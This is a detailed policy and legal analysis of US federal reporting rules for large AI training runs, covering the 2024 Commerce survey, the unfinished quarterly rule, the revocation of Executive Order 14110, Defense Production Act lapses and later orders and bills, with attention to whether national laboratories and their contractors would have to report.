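A laboratory that wants a capable language model has little reason to train one from scratch when it can fine-tune a model that a company has already released. Fine-tuning means training a model further on a smaller set of data to adapt it to a task. The Federal Register proposal explicitly includes fine-tuning in its definition of training, but BIS did not explain whether a laboratory would have to add the operations the company had already used to its own.

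The proposal's wording favours counting only the new training. It applies to anyone "conducting any AI model training run" above 10^26, and it defines a training run as any process by which a model learns from data. A laboratory that fine-tunes one of Meta's Llama models conducts the fine-tuning run, but it did not conduct Meta's original run.

The order's wording, however, suggests that the threshold applies to the model rather than to a single training run, because it covers any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. A fine-tuned copy of a model above the threshold still depends on all the earlier computing, so it would be odd to count only an hour of fine-tuning as its training.

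Adding the earlier compute would have strange results, because fine-tuning can be very cheap. In one stage described in *Thomson*, 16 chips ran for just under three hours:

16 × 10,674 seconds × 2.25 × 10^15 × 0.30 ≈ 1.2 × 10^20 operations.

If the original model were above 10^26, a laboratory with 16 chips could become the developer of a reportable model in a morning by adapting it. BIS would then receive a report from everyone who adapted the model, most of whom would not know how much compute the original took. *Thomson* apparently counts only the operations in its own stages when it compares its models with the European Union's threshold of 10^25.

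But there is a serious argument for adding it. The order asked who possessed a model's weights and how they protected them. A thief who steals a fine-tuned copy from a laboratory gets nearly all the capabilities of the company's original model, and the company's report would not describe the laboratory's security. With very little compute, fine-tuning can also remove a model's safeguards or teach it something dangerous.

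The narrower reading also has a loophole. If each run counts separately, a developer could train a model in two stages of 9 × 10^25 operations and report neither. The proposal has no rule against this, but BIS would probably have added one that treated successive stages by the same developer as one run. That would be a sensible compromise, since developers would have to add up their own work but not anyone else's.

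For a model trained on biological data, counting only the laboratory's own run can put it over the reporting threshold even when counting the model's whole history would not. Suppose a laboratory takes Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta trained mostly on text with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and trains it further on DNA sequences with another 2 × 10^23. Frontier could do the additional training in under 11 hours. If only the laboratory's run counts, the data are entirely biological and the run exceeds the 10^23 threshold. If the model's whole history counts, the data are mostly text, so the 10^26 threshold applies and the model is well below it.

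For general models, the question made little practical difference while the order was in force. Of the models whose weights a laboratory could download at the time, Llama 3.1 405B has the highest compute estimate on Epoch AI's list. Even with Meta's compute included, a laboratory would have had to add 6.2 × 10^25 operations to reach the threshold, which would take about 45 days on all of El Capitan. The question would have mattered only if a company had privately given a laboratory the weights of a larger model.

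It matters more now because the Energy Department is building much of its AI work on company models through the Genesis Mission. Axios' *Reflection AI to power Genesis Mission* (2026) describes an agreement under which Reflection will give the department models to customise and use the department's computers. In July 2026, Meta described projects at Berkeley Lab that use its models.

The most ambitious of these projects is Genesis-Science-1, which the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced in August as the first in a series of open models for science. The department's partner company, Arcee, plans a model in the trillion-parameter class, built on the next generation of its Trinity models. Arcee has obtained the computers and will do the training, while government scientists will supply data, choose problems and test the results. Under the order's wording, the developer is therefore mainly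 Arcee, though a laboratory that helps shape the training might count as a joint developer.

Whether Genesis-Science-1 will exceed 10^26 operations depends mostly on its design. A dense model with a trillion parameters would cross the threshold after about 17 trillion tokens, which is a normal amount of data for a large model. But according to Argonne National Laboratory, Arcee's earlier 400-billion-parameter model, Trinity Large, is a mixture of experts. If Genesis-Science-1 is too, and uses 50 billion parameters for each token, it would need over 330 trillion tokens to cross the threshold. It would then be much more likely to stay below 10^26, even counting the compute used to train the underlying Trinity model.

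### Unpublished and classified runs

Researchers often publish papers about training on supercomputers to show how fast their software runs, and they may leave out details needed to estimate the compute used. The Lincoln Laboratory paper, for example, states that the model and dataset "are not the subject of this paper" and describes the model only in the detail needed to discuss its speed. A team may also publish a test of its software that lasts a few iterations, then use the software for a long run that it never describes.

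Classified work is a much bigger gap. Outsiders cannot see which jobs El Capitan runs in Livermore's secure facility. Lincoln Laboratory's computing centre serves thousands of users at several levels of security, and its papers cover only what those users may discuss publicly. Outsiders have no training records to examine for the intelligence agencies.

The calculations above still limit what could have been run on the machines whose size is public. El Capitan debuted about nine weeks before the order was revoked. In that time, it could not have finished a run of 10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, and in 8-bit arithmetic the run would have occupied the machine for more than half of the period. Livermore could have started earlier, during installation and testing, but a new supercomputer is rarely reliable enough for such a run at that stage. The public record cannot rule out a secret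 run above 10^23 operations on biological data, which would have taken an hour or two.

Epoch AI argues that the largest models of any period are likely to be publicly known. That is a fair assumption about companies, which need customers and investors to hear about their models, but an intelligence agency has reason to keep its models secret. Still, a secret run of 10^26 operations in 2024 would have required tens of thousands of the newest chips for several months, when every large AI company was trying to buy them. An agency would have found it harder to hide buying the chips than to hide the model, unless it rented the machines from a cloud company.

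## The administrative record: what Commerce collected, proposed and dropped

BIS appears to have collected AI reports under the order only once, through the survey of January 2024. In September it proposed to follow the survey with quarterly reports, but Trump revoked the order four months later, before BIS had issued a final rule. In its account of the survey, BIS mentions only companies and names none of them. A national laboratory may have received the survey, but that is unlikely.

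### The 2024 survey

The White House stated in January 2024 that the Commerce Department had started requiring companies to report on the most powerful AI models, including the results of safety tests, and on large computing clusters. Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting Development* (2024), published eight months later, concluded that the White House had apparently been referring to the survey that BIS described in its September proposal.

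BIS described the survey only briefly in the Federal Register. It wrote that it had surveyed companies "identified as developing or planning to develop" potential dual-use foundation models, and that the information it collected met the requirements of section 4.2(a). It didn't explain how it had identified the companies. The questions must have covered the section's main subjects: training activity, the security of the training process, the model weights and red-team results. They probably also covered computing clusters, which the section includes and the White House had mentioned.

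BIS therefore chose the recipients by their models, so an organisation with a large cluster and no plans for a large model would not have been on the list, even though the order's cluster clause applied to it. A national laboratory fits that description better than any AI company. BIS probably missed little by this in January 2024, because Frontier was well below the cluster threshold, Aurora was not yet open to general users, and El Capitan's debut was ten months away.

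Officials' public statements at the time explained the purpose of the survey and came too early to describe the replies. Three days after BIS sent the survey, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act* (Boak, 2024) quoted Ben Buchanan, the White House special adviser on AI, as saying that the government wanted "to know AI systems are safe before they're released to the public". That is a reason to question companies that sell chatbots, but it hardly applies to a model that a weapons laboratory trains for its own classified work and never releases.

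Boak also reported that the companies had committed to a set of categories for safety tests but did not yet have to follow a common standard, so their replies on red-teaming must have been hard to compare. Two companies could each report that their model had passed a test on biological weapons after asking very different questions.

According to the same article, nine federal agencies, including the Defense Department, had completed risk assessments on the use of AI in critical infrastructure. So the White House was collecting AI information from agencies in the same three months, but through direct assignments rather than a DPA survey.

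BIS's proposal refers to "companies that completed the survey", so more than one company replied. Companies that had already submitted complete information would have to report any additions or changes since the survey, which suggests BIS had not been receiving regular updates. The order called for information "on an ongoing basis", but BIS seems to have had only one set of replies, from early 2024, which would cover later developments only where companies had described their plans. El Capitan and xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis both came into service after those replies.

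The survey probably also left out biological models. In September 2024, more than seven months after the Commerce Department's deadline for imposing the requirement, BIS still described a separate survey for models above the 10^23 threshold as a future step. It is unclear whether BIS ever sent that survey. If it didn't, nobody collected reports under the only threshold that a national laboratory could easily have crossed.

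### How to find out whether a laboratory received the survey

A request under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which gives the public a right to federal records, is the obvious way to find out who received the survey. It would almost certainly not produce the replies. Section 705 of the DPA protects information that respondents give in confidence, and BIS tells recipients of its current surveys that individual answers are exempt from FOIA, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon and Commerce Launch National Survey to Tear Down Additive Manufacturing Barriers* (2026), a reprint of a government press release.

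Section 705 protects a list of recipients less clearly than it protects responses, because BIS wrote the list itself. BIS could still object that the list would reveal which companies were planning very large models. This objection would be weaker for a national laboratory, which has no competitors to hide its plans from.

A narrow request would work better than a broad one. A requester could ask BIS for any covering letter it sent with the survey to UT-Battelle, which runs Oak Ridge, or to another operating contractor. The requester could also ask the Energy Department, since the government owns most of the records its contractors receive in their work, normally including the laboratory's copy of a survey.

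The blank questionnaire may already be public. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, nobody has to answer a covered federal questionnaire unless it displays a valid control number from the White House's budget office. BIS has a standing approval, number 0694-0119, for its industry surveys, and the proposal directs readers to a government website with earlier surveys under that number and their background materials. If BIS used the same approval for the January 2024 questionnaire, the questions should be on that site.

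The word "companies" could cover a laboratory's operating contractor, since UT-Battelle, which runs Oak Ridge National Laboratory, is a company. But BIS was looking for developers of models trained with close to 10^26 operations, and the largest published training runs on Energy Department machines were thousands of times smaller, so BIS had little reason to put an operating contractor on the list.

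### The proposed quarterly procedure

The proposal would have required a covered U.S. person to notify BIS by email if it was engaged in an "applicable activity" or planned one within six months. The applicable activities were training a model with more than 10^26 operations and acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster above the threshold. Notices would have been due on 15 April, 15 July, 15 October and 15 January, and each would have had to list the activities planned for the following six months.

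The notice would have been brief. BIS would then have sent detailed questions, which the respondent would have had 30 days to answer. If a notice or an answer was incomplete, BIS would have asked for a corrected version within 14 days, as many times as necessary. Answers to follow-up questions would have been due in seven days unless the respondent asked for an extension. After a quarter with an applicable activity, the respondent would have had to write to BIS in each of the next seven quarters, even if only to confirm that it had nothing to report.

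This example assumes that the rule had taken effect by April 2025 and that an operating contractor planned to train a model with just over 10^26 operations on a machine like El Capitan. Training would take about 73 days at 35 per cent utilisation, so a run starting on 1 July would end on 12 September. The proposal sets no deadline for BIS to send its questions, so the example uses invented dates for them.

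| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 April 2025 | The contractor sends its first notice, covering plans up to 15 October |
| 1 May | BIS sends its questions |
| 31 May | The contractor's answers are due (30 days) |
| 9 June | BIS tells the contractor that the answers are incomplete |
| 23 June | Corrected answers are due (14 days) |
| 30 June | BIS asks a follow-up question |
| 1 July | Training begins |
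| 7 July | The follow-up answer is due (7 days) |
| 15 July | The contractor sends its second notice, with the run under way |
| 12 September | Training ends |
| 15 October | The contractor sends its third notice, covering the quarter in which the run ended |
| 15 January 2026 to 15 July 2027 | The contractor confirms seven times that it has nothing to report |

The contractor would have written to BIS on ten quarterly dates about a ten-week training run. BIS would not have had complete answers until eight days before training began, and it could not have used the rule to stop or delay the run, because the procedure had no approval step.

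Whether the contractor would have owed the third notice depends on which part of the proposal one reads. In its explanatory text, BIS wrote that respondents would report activities from the quarter and those planned for the next six months. The operative text on notices mentions only planned activities. If a notice covered only plans, the contractor would have had nothing to report on 15 October, and its seven confirmations would have run from then to April 2027.

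The difference matters more for a developer that decides quickly. A laboratory could have approved the run on 16 April, a day after the first notice was due, started at once and finished by the end of June. By 15 July the run would have been neither planned nor under way. The explanatory text would have required a report on it, but the operative text arguably would not. BIS would have needed to fix this in a final rule, since the explanatory text isn't legally binding.

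Clusters raise a similar problem. The operative text treats getting a cluster as a one-time event, so a laboratory with a new machine could have reported it once and then confirmed for seven quarters that it had no applicable activities, even though the machine was still in use. Under the explanatory text, respondents would file reports for as long as they meet the requirements, which could be five years or more for a supercomputer.

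The trigger for models was also broader than the order's concern with dangerous capabilities. BIS wrote that the requirements were meant for dual-use foundation models, but the operative text covers "any AI model training run" above 10^26 operations. A laboratory that trained a weather model on that scale would have had to send a notice. BIS would then have asked mostly about dual-use foundation models, and the laboratory could presumably have replied that it had none. This minor nuisance would have fallen more on scientific laboratories than on companies whose largest models are general-purpose.

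BIS also administers export controls, and Mayer Brown expected the reports to help BIS decide whether to impose further licensing controls on AI. This lends some support to Mehra's suspicion that the reports were meant to prepare for regulation, though BIS had justified them by citing the needs of defense manufacturers.

### "Between zero and 15 companies"

BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds in September 2024, and described them all as "well-resourced technology companies". On its face, this is good evidence that BIS wasn't thinking about government developers, because the estimate covers clusters as well as models, and anyone listing the owners of very large American computers would normally think of the Energy Department early.

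Other details in the proposal point the same way. BIS chose "Computing Infrastructure Providers, Data Processing, Web Hosting, and Related Services" as the most suitable industry category for its respondents, a category unlikely to include a physics laboratory. It also said that it runs its industry surveys at the request of agencies such as the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA. Nothing in that description suggests that federal agencies also answer the surveys.

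But the estimate comes from a passage written to satisfy the Regulatory Flexibility Act, which requires an agency to consider whether a new rule would burden small businesses, small non-profit organisations or the governments of places with fewer than 50,000 people. BIS had to show that nobody in those groups would be reporting. A federal laboratory isn't in any of them, so BIS had no reason to mention one, whether or not the rule covered it.

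The estimate could also be true even if the rule covered laboratories. It describes who was over the thresholds when BIS published the proposal, and no Energy Department machine clearly was. BIS expected the number of covered U.S. persons to grow as the technology developed. Its definition of "company" specifically included academic institutions and research centers, which suggests that it did not expect the rule to cover only technology firms in the future.

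The range is odd because BIS had by then sent a mandatory survey to the companies most likely to be over the thresholds, and should have known whether the number was closer to zero or 15. The survey may have been out of date or incomplete. Or BIS may have wanted to protect confidentiality, because an exact number could have revealed what companies had told it if only two or three were over the thresholds. Confidentiality may also be why BIS cited Epoch AI's public list of models, not its own survey, for the claim that hardly any existing model exceeded 10^26 operations.

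BIS did expect at least one company to report. It estimated the burden on new respondents at 5,000 hours a year, which for 15 companies would be about 330 hours each, or eight weeks of one person's work. This is consistent with an estimate that starts at zero, because a company would have had to report a planned run before it had crossed any threshold.

The estimate is therefore decent evidence that BIS did not expect a laboratory to report in 2024, but weak evidence that it would have excused one from reporting in 2027.

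### Comments on the proposal

BIS accepted comments in docket BIS-2024-0047 until 11 October 2024. It was particularly interested in how often respondents should report, how it should collect and store the sensitive information, and where to set the thresholds. It welcomed comments on every aspect of the proposal but did not specifically ask who should have to report.

It is unclear whether any university, research body or campaign group asked BIS to include or exempt government developers. Such a request would be in the public docket unless the commenter had marked that part as confidential business information. Universities had more reason to write than federal agencies did, because BIS's definition of "company" named academic institutions. An agency with an objection would probably have raised it privately within the government.

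Omaar, writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, objected to using computing power as the test. In *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, Omaar wrote that computing thresholds may miss high-performing models and could burden open-source projects.

The point about missed models is a good one, because the two longest Mula runs on Aurora used the same number of operations but produced models of very different ability. If the amount of computation predicts ability this badly within one team's work, a threshold based on it will sometimes miss a capable model and include a useless one.

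The best argument for a computing threshold is that nobody can test a model before it exists. BIS wanted notice of training runs up to six months ahead, when a developer knows roughly how much computing it will use but can only guess at what the finished model will be able to do. The threshold also only determined which developers had to answer BIS's questions, including those about safety test results, and didn't classify any model as dangerous.

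BIS's own reply was that it would update the thresholds as technology advanced. This doesn't answer Omaar's objection. BIS expected the updates to limit how many more organisations had to report, which implies raising the thresholds, and higher thresholds would miss more of the small, efficient models.

The concern about open-source projects was less pressing at the time. Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model that anyone could download while the order was in force, used well under half of 10^26 operations, and its developer, Meta, is not a volunteer project. The problem would have come later and affected any laboratory that publishes its models, because the order required developers to report who possessed a model's weights and how they were protected. Once a developer has put the weights on the internet, anyone can have them and the developer no longer protects them.

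The objection about missed models applies to government developers in a specific way, because the operative text of the proposal left out the order's lower threshold for biological models. BIS would have received a notice about a weather model just above 10^26 operations but not about a biology model at 10^24, even though the biology model could well be more worrying.

### The revocation

Trump revoked the order on his first day in office through Executive Order 14148, which also rescinded many of Biden's other orders and memoranda. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, directing White House advisers and agency heads to review everything the government had done under the old order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind any action that conflicted with the new policy of sustaining American dominance in AI. The review covered both the survey and the proposal, but it is unclear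 what the reviewers concluded about either.

BIS ran out of time to finalize the rule, as only 101 days passed between the end of the comment period and the revocation. Even if BIS had finalized it by the end of 2024, the first quarterly notices would have been due on 15 January 2025, five days before Trump took office.

There is no sign that BIS has since finalized the rule. It is unclear whether BIS formally withdrew the proposal, but this makes little difference because a proposed rule is not binding. The proposal relied on the revoked order for its instructions and thresholds, so to revive it BIS would have had to write a new justification, and it would have been wise to ask for new comments.

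The revocation also removed the instructions to collect reports on biological models and to keep the thresholds up to date. The DPA still protects the confidentiality of what companies had already submitted. The revocation did not require BIS to destroy those submissions, so the government may still hold them.

### What the revocation left in place

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gets its survey power from the DPA and Executive Order 13603, President Barack Obama's 2012 order delegating powers under the Act, not from Biden's AI order. These are the legal basis for its general regulation on industry surveys, Part 702 of Title 15 of the Code of Federal Regulations. On a web page for another survey, BIS cites section 705 of the DPA and Part 702 as its authority to require answers from "identified entities". The proposal would have added a section on quarterly reports to Part 702 and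 the AI order to the regulation's legal basis. Because that amendment was not adopted, the revocation of the AI order left Part 702 unchanged.

The DPA itself has been less secure, because most of it expires unless Congress renews it. It lapsed on 30 September 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025) explains that Congress revived it that November in Public Law 119-37. Funding under that law began on 12 November, according to the Service's *Overview of Continuing Appropriations for FY2026 (Division A of P.L. 119-37)*, so the gap lasted about six weeks. The DPA had lapsed once before in the past 40 years, from October 1990 to August 1991.

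Congress has since extended the Act in short steps:

| Law | Date of the law | New expiry date |
|---|---|---|
| Public Law 119-37 | November 2025 | 30 January 2026 |
| National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026 | December 2025 | 30 September 2026 |
| Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2027 | September 2026 | 11 December 2026 |

The Senate passed the latest DPA extension by 90 votes to 6 and the House by 370 to 48, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The same bill kept federal agencies funded, so the votes are poor evidence of how strongly Congress supports the DPA.

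A pending bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), would renew the Act for longer, until 30 September 2031. A House committee approved it 41 to 0 in April 2026, but according to the Congressional Research Service, nobody had introduced a companion bill in the Senate by mid-August. The bill would raise the maximum fine for ignoring a demand for information from $10,000 to $100,000 and stop the President from using the information power to obtain sensitive personal data. Even the higher fine would matter little to an AI company, so the possible year in prison would remain the more serious threat.

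### What a lapse does to the survey power

BIS may keep its survey power for two years after the DPA lapses. Section 705 lets the President obtain information while the Act is in effect and for two years afterwards, although the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) does not list it among the four sections of the Act that never expire.

BIS could probably have sent surveys during the lapse of 2025, because section 705 has a two-year extension that only matters after the Act has expired. If section 705 expired with the rest of the Act, the extension would never have any effect, and courts usually avoid reading a statute in a way that makes part of it pointless. A company that wanted to refuse would still have had a respectable argument that section 705 and its extension had expired with the Act.

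Other DPA powers have no such extension. The law firm Haynes Boone advised in *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders* that agencies could not issue new contracts with DPA priority during the lapse, but could arguably still place orders under existing ones. That advice concerned government purchases and doesn't settle what happens to surveys.

### Whether Commerce could send a new AI survey

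In early December 2026, BIS could send AI companies a new mandatory survey without an executive order like Biden's. The DPA is in force until 11 December, and other agencies are treating it as in force. The Department of the Interior's *Interior Priorities and Allocation System* (2026), a new regulation under another part of the Act, was due for publication on 4 December.

BIS is also using its survey power under section 705. On 16 November 2026 it began sending a survey to about 500 organisations involved in additive manufacturing, the industrial form of 3D printing, in partnership with the Defense Department (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). According to Newsroom America, the two agencies want to know what makes it slow and expensive to qualify 3D-printed parts for military use, and the questions cover investment, software and how heavily companies use their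 machines. BIS could plausibly ask similar questions about AI clusters.

BIS could send an AI survey without issuing a new regulation. The survey would need a purpose connected with the defense industrial base and, if it fell under the Paperwork Reduction Act, a valid control number. BIS also could not demand data that a federal agency already has. The obstacle is political, since the administration would have to want the information and consider the survey compatible with its AI policy.

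A new survey would still be weaker than the proposed rule. BIS could come close to a quarterly system by surveying the same companies every three months, but under Part 702 only those who receive a survey have to answer it, so BIS would miss any developer it didn't know about. The proposed rule would have required even those developers to report without being asked.

That list could include the contractors that operate the national laboratories, whose position under the DPA is much clearer than the Energy Department's. The 3D-printing survey may show whether BIS considers them. Oak Ridge has a large research centre for additive manufacturing, so if BIS left its operator, UT-Battelle, out of that survey, it would probably leave it out of one on AI too.

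## Later orders, laws and public records: which of them reach government developers

No published federal law or order in force in December 2026 appears to require government developers to make the kind of report that section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 described. They must disclose some things about their AI, such as the tools their officials use and the research software they write, but these duties rarely cover training plans, model weights or safety tests. The federal rules for companies come closer to covering those subjects, but they are voluntary or still pending in Congress.

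### Two gaps

Trump's revocation of the order explains only part of the gap in information about government developers, because much of that information had never been reportable. Federal agencies probably had no duty to report, and BIS seems never to have surveyed an operating contractor. BIS also had no working procedure for classified machines and had postponed its survey of biological models. The revocation did not immediately reduce what the Commerce Department knew about government developers.

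The revocation mostly removed requirements on companies, which no longer had to keep the government informed of their largest training runs. If BIS had finalised its proposed rule in time for an April 2025 deadline, seven quarterly deadlines would have passed by December 2026.

When the order ended, operating contractors lost a reporting duty that had not yet had a practical effect. If the order had survived and BIS had asked, Argonne's contractor would have had to report Solstice, whose planned capacity is well above the cluster threshold. That report would have added little, because Nvidia has already published the machine's site and number of chips. Reports on the models that scientists train on Solstice would have been more informative, because nobody has to announce those models.

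If a president reissued the order word for word, the companies would therefore have to report again, and some contractors would be covered too. Agencies and most classified programmes would still not be covered, as was probably the case in 2024.

### The Genesis Mission order

The Genesis Mission is the government's programme for applying AI to science. The White House's *Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025), which Trump signed on 24 November, gave the Energy Secretary 90 days to identify the federal computing, storage and networking resources available to support the programme. These include the Energy Department's own machines, cloud systems and resources available through industry partners.

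The national laboratories are clearly included, since the Genesis order makes their supercomputers part of the programme's shared platform. The order sets no minimum size for machines, so the inventory should include Frontier, which was far below the 2023 threshold. But the inventory covers only resources "available to support the Mission", which would leave out a machine that an intelligence agency keeps for itself. The order also doesn't require the Secretary to record each machine's location or theoretical peak performance, or to send the inventory to anyone or publish it.

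The Secretary also had 120 days to identify an initial set of data and model assets and where they came from. This list is the closest the Genesis order comes to a register of government models, but it covers only inputs useful to the programme, so it need not include a laboratory's other models.

The programme's main report goes to the President every year, through his science adviser and the director of the White House budget office. It must describe the platform's status and capabilities, how far the laboratories have connected their systems, who uses the platform, what research it has produced, what the private partnerships have achieved and what further authority the programme needs. The section on capabilities would presumably give some idea of total computing power. The Secretary does not have to describe planned training runs, the protection of weights or the results of safety tests.

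The first report was due on 24 November 2026. It is unclear whether the Secretary delivered it on time, and the Genesis order does not require the report to be published.

LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that an executive order can't create new funding or legal authority. That limits what the Genesis Mission can build, but it doesn't explain why subjects are missing from the report. The President needs no new law to question his own Energy Secretary, so the White House could have added Executive Order 14110's questions in a sentence or two.

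A separate law, section 50404 of Public Law 119-21, may give outsiders more than a report would. In a notice on that section, the Department of Energy (2025) announced a public-private consortium to prepare the laboratories' scientific data and build "self-improving AI models" from it. The department must provide the models to the scientific community, so scientists could test them directly instead of relying on someone else's summary of the tests. They could not tell from a model how many operations its training took unless the developers also published the amount of training data. The department may also meet its duty by offering access through a cloud service, which would not give scientists the weights.

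### Early access under Executive Order 14409

The Trump administration's closest substitute for section 4.2 is a voluntary scheme. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which instructed several departments to design a framework for AI developers to show the government their most capable models before release.

The National Security Agency helps run a classified process for measuring how well AI models perform at cyber operations, and its director decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer may ask the government whether a model under development meets that standard. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. Developers and officials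 can also choose those partners together.

Unlike section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110, this part of Executive Order 14409 is triggered by a model's cyber skill, regardless of how many operations were used in training. The government gets access to the model and can run its own tests, but the developer does not have to explain its future training plans or who holds the weights. The order also rules out using this part to create a mandatory licence for new models.

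The text doesn't define "AI developers", and a national laboratory would be one in everyday language. But the scheme makes little sense for government models. Its 30-day period ends with a planned release to other partners, and a laboratory may never release a model it trains for weapons research. An agency would also be volunteering to give the federal government access to a model that the government already has.

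A contractor is a better fit. If UT-Battelle trained a model at Oak Ridge that was very good at finding software flaws, and wanted to share it with power companies, it could ask the NSA for an assessment, just as a private company could. If the NSA had trained the model itself, the agency's own director would decide whether the model was covered, though he would have to consult other officials.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the scheme could miss important models even from companies if major developers refuse to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short. Earlier agreements gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology access to new models from Anthropic and OpenAI but did not include every leading company or make the test results public.

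The Congressional Research Service also mentions that the administration has required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. Companies may therefore feel less free to decline than the word "voluntary" suggests. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the arrangement a "de facto" licensing system. That description is hard to assess without the rules, and such a system has no obvious equivalent for government developers.

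### The unpublished framework

The White House has kept those rules secret. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 3 August that officials had met their deadline for the framework but would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and Conner described it as unpublished in mid-October.

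In *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, Stan (2026) reported that large companies had read the unpublished framework and that the White House had largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the framework published.

One question Conner lists is which models the framework covers, so it could conceivably include a procedure for government developers, though the published text of Executive Order 14409 gives no reason to expect one. An agency wouldn't need a public framework to send a model to the NSA, because officials could arrange that between themselves. The secrecy matters more to an operating contractor or a university that trains models on government machines, since its lawyers may be unable to find out whether officials expect it to take part.

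### Bills in Congress

The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), would legally require some disclosures that are now voluntary. Representative Jay Obernolte introduced it on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors from both parties. According to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), the bill would require model descriptions, risk-management plans, independent audits and incident reports, with heavier duties for larger developers.

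The bill's size tests seem to have been written with companies in mind. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) puts a developer in the "large" tier if it has gross revenues above $50 million and at least $1 billion in qualifying expenditures. For the "very large" tier, the thresholds are $5 billion and $10 billion. Congress funds federal agencies mainly through appropriations, which are not normally called revenue, so an agency could spend several billion dollars on AI and still not meet the revenue test.

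UT-Battelle's position is less clear. Its fee was far below $50 million a year, but the bill might count the Energy Department's cost reimbursements as revenue, much as New Mexico taxed similar contractors' gross receipts. The spending test would be harder to meet, since a laboratory's contractor would need $1 billion in qualifying expenditures.

A laboratory could also argue that the bill does not cover its model. *The FRONTIER Act* (House of Representatives, 2026) describes its purpose as federal oversight of frontier AI "in interstate and foreign commerce", and a model that government scientists train for their own research is not obviously in commerce. But courts have usually read "interstate and foreign commerce" broadly, and the argument would be weaker for a laboratory that licensed its model to companies. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, described the targets as a "handful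 of companies", which suggests that the sponsors were not thinking of laboratories.

House leaders sent the bill to two committees on the day Obernolte introduced it (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported on 17 September that none of that summer's AI bills had reached the House floor. By late November the sponsors had released a revised outline that would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, but Congress had not passed a frontier AI law. *Congress's Bipartisan AI Regulation Push Is Stalling on Committee Turf Fights* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the delay to committees competing for control of the subject. If Congress created the office, the Commerce Department, which sent the 2024 survey, would again be a centre for information about AI companies.

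A Senate bill from October 2026 is closer to the order in the information it would require. Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand proposed the Insider Threat Reporting and Security Guidance Act, which Vincent (2026) describes in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*. Companies with Defense Department AI deals worth at least $100 million would have to tell the department about their security practices, who has access to the weights, and any theft, sabotage or worrying behaviour by their models.

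A company would have to certify at least every 90 days that its information was still accurate. It would have to report an incident such as the theft of model weights within 72 hours, and a serious flaw within seven days of learning that it was serious.

The bill would not cover UT-Battelle for its work at Oak Ridge, because that contract is with the Energy Department. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology runs Lincoln Laboratory for the Defense Department, but a contract to run a whole laboratory probably would not count as a contract for AI unless the department wrote its regulations very broadly.

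The bill could still indirectly produce some information about laboratories. Reflection, for instance, is one of eight companies that agreed in May 2026 to put their AI on the Defense Department's classified networks, and it is also supplying models for the Energy Department to customize under the Genesis Mission. If Reflection's defense deal is worth $100 million, the company would have to report who has access to its weights, which could include staff at a national laboratory. The report would not have to describe a model that the laboratory's own scientists had trained from scratch.

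There is no sign that the Senate has passed the Banks–Gillibrand bill. The Congressional Research Service lists other proposals, including H.R. 6356, which would require developers to evaluate certain models before using them. In *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) reports that the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation wants developers to disclose how they use AI to build new models, but that its proposal, too, is about firms.

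California and New York have passed laws on frontier models (Pillsbury, 2026), but a state generally cannot regulate a federal agency without permission from Congress.

### Agencies' inventories of AI uses

Most federal agencies have to list their uses of AI every year. Congress required this in the Advancing American AI Act, part of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2023, so Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110 did not affect it. Trump had also ordered inventories in December 2020.

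*Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025), issued by the White House's Office of Management and Budget, gave agencies until 22 December 2025 to submit their AI inventories and until 28 January 2026 to publish what they could. It covers AI still in development as well as finished tools, whether the agency built it or someone else built it for the agency. A model in training at a national laboratory should therefore appear in an inventory.

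A national laboratory's AI usually doesn't have to appear in the agency inventories. One reason is the definition of "agency". OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the memorandum that requires the inventories, excludes government-owned facilities that contractors operate, "including laboratories engaged in national defense research and production activities". This exclusion covers the 16 laboratories that contractors run. The National Energy Technology Laboratory is run by federal staff, so it still counts as part of an agency.

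The same definition supports the argument that the order's reporting requirement could reach contractors. The order took its meaning of "agency" from the same statute, so an operating contractor could not claim to be one of the "agencies" to which the order gave separate instructions. For the annual inventories, not being an agency helps the contractor.

The other reason is that OMB leaves out basic and applied research. Agencies must still list research if it aims to develop a particular AI application for agency use, if the AI already significantly influences decisions about individuals, or if there is an approved agreement to move the AI into agency operations. The Energy Department must therefore list a tool that a laboratory is building to sort the department's grant applications. Argonne's AuroraGPT project looks like research, so it can stay off the list.

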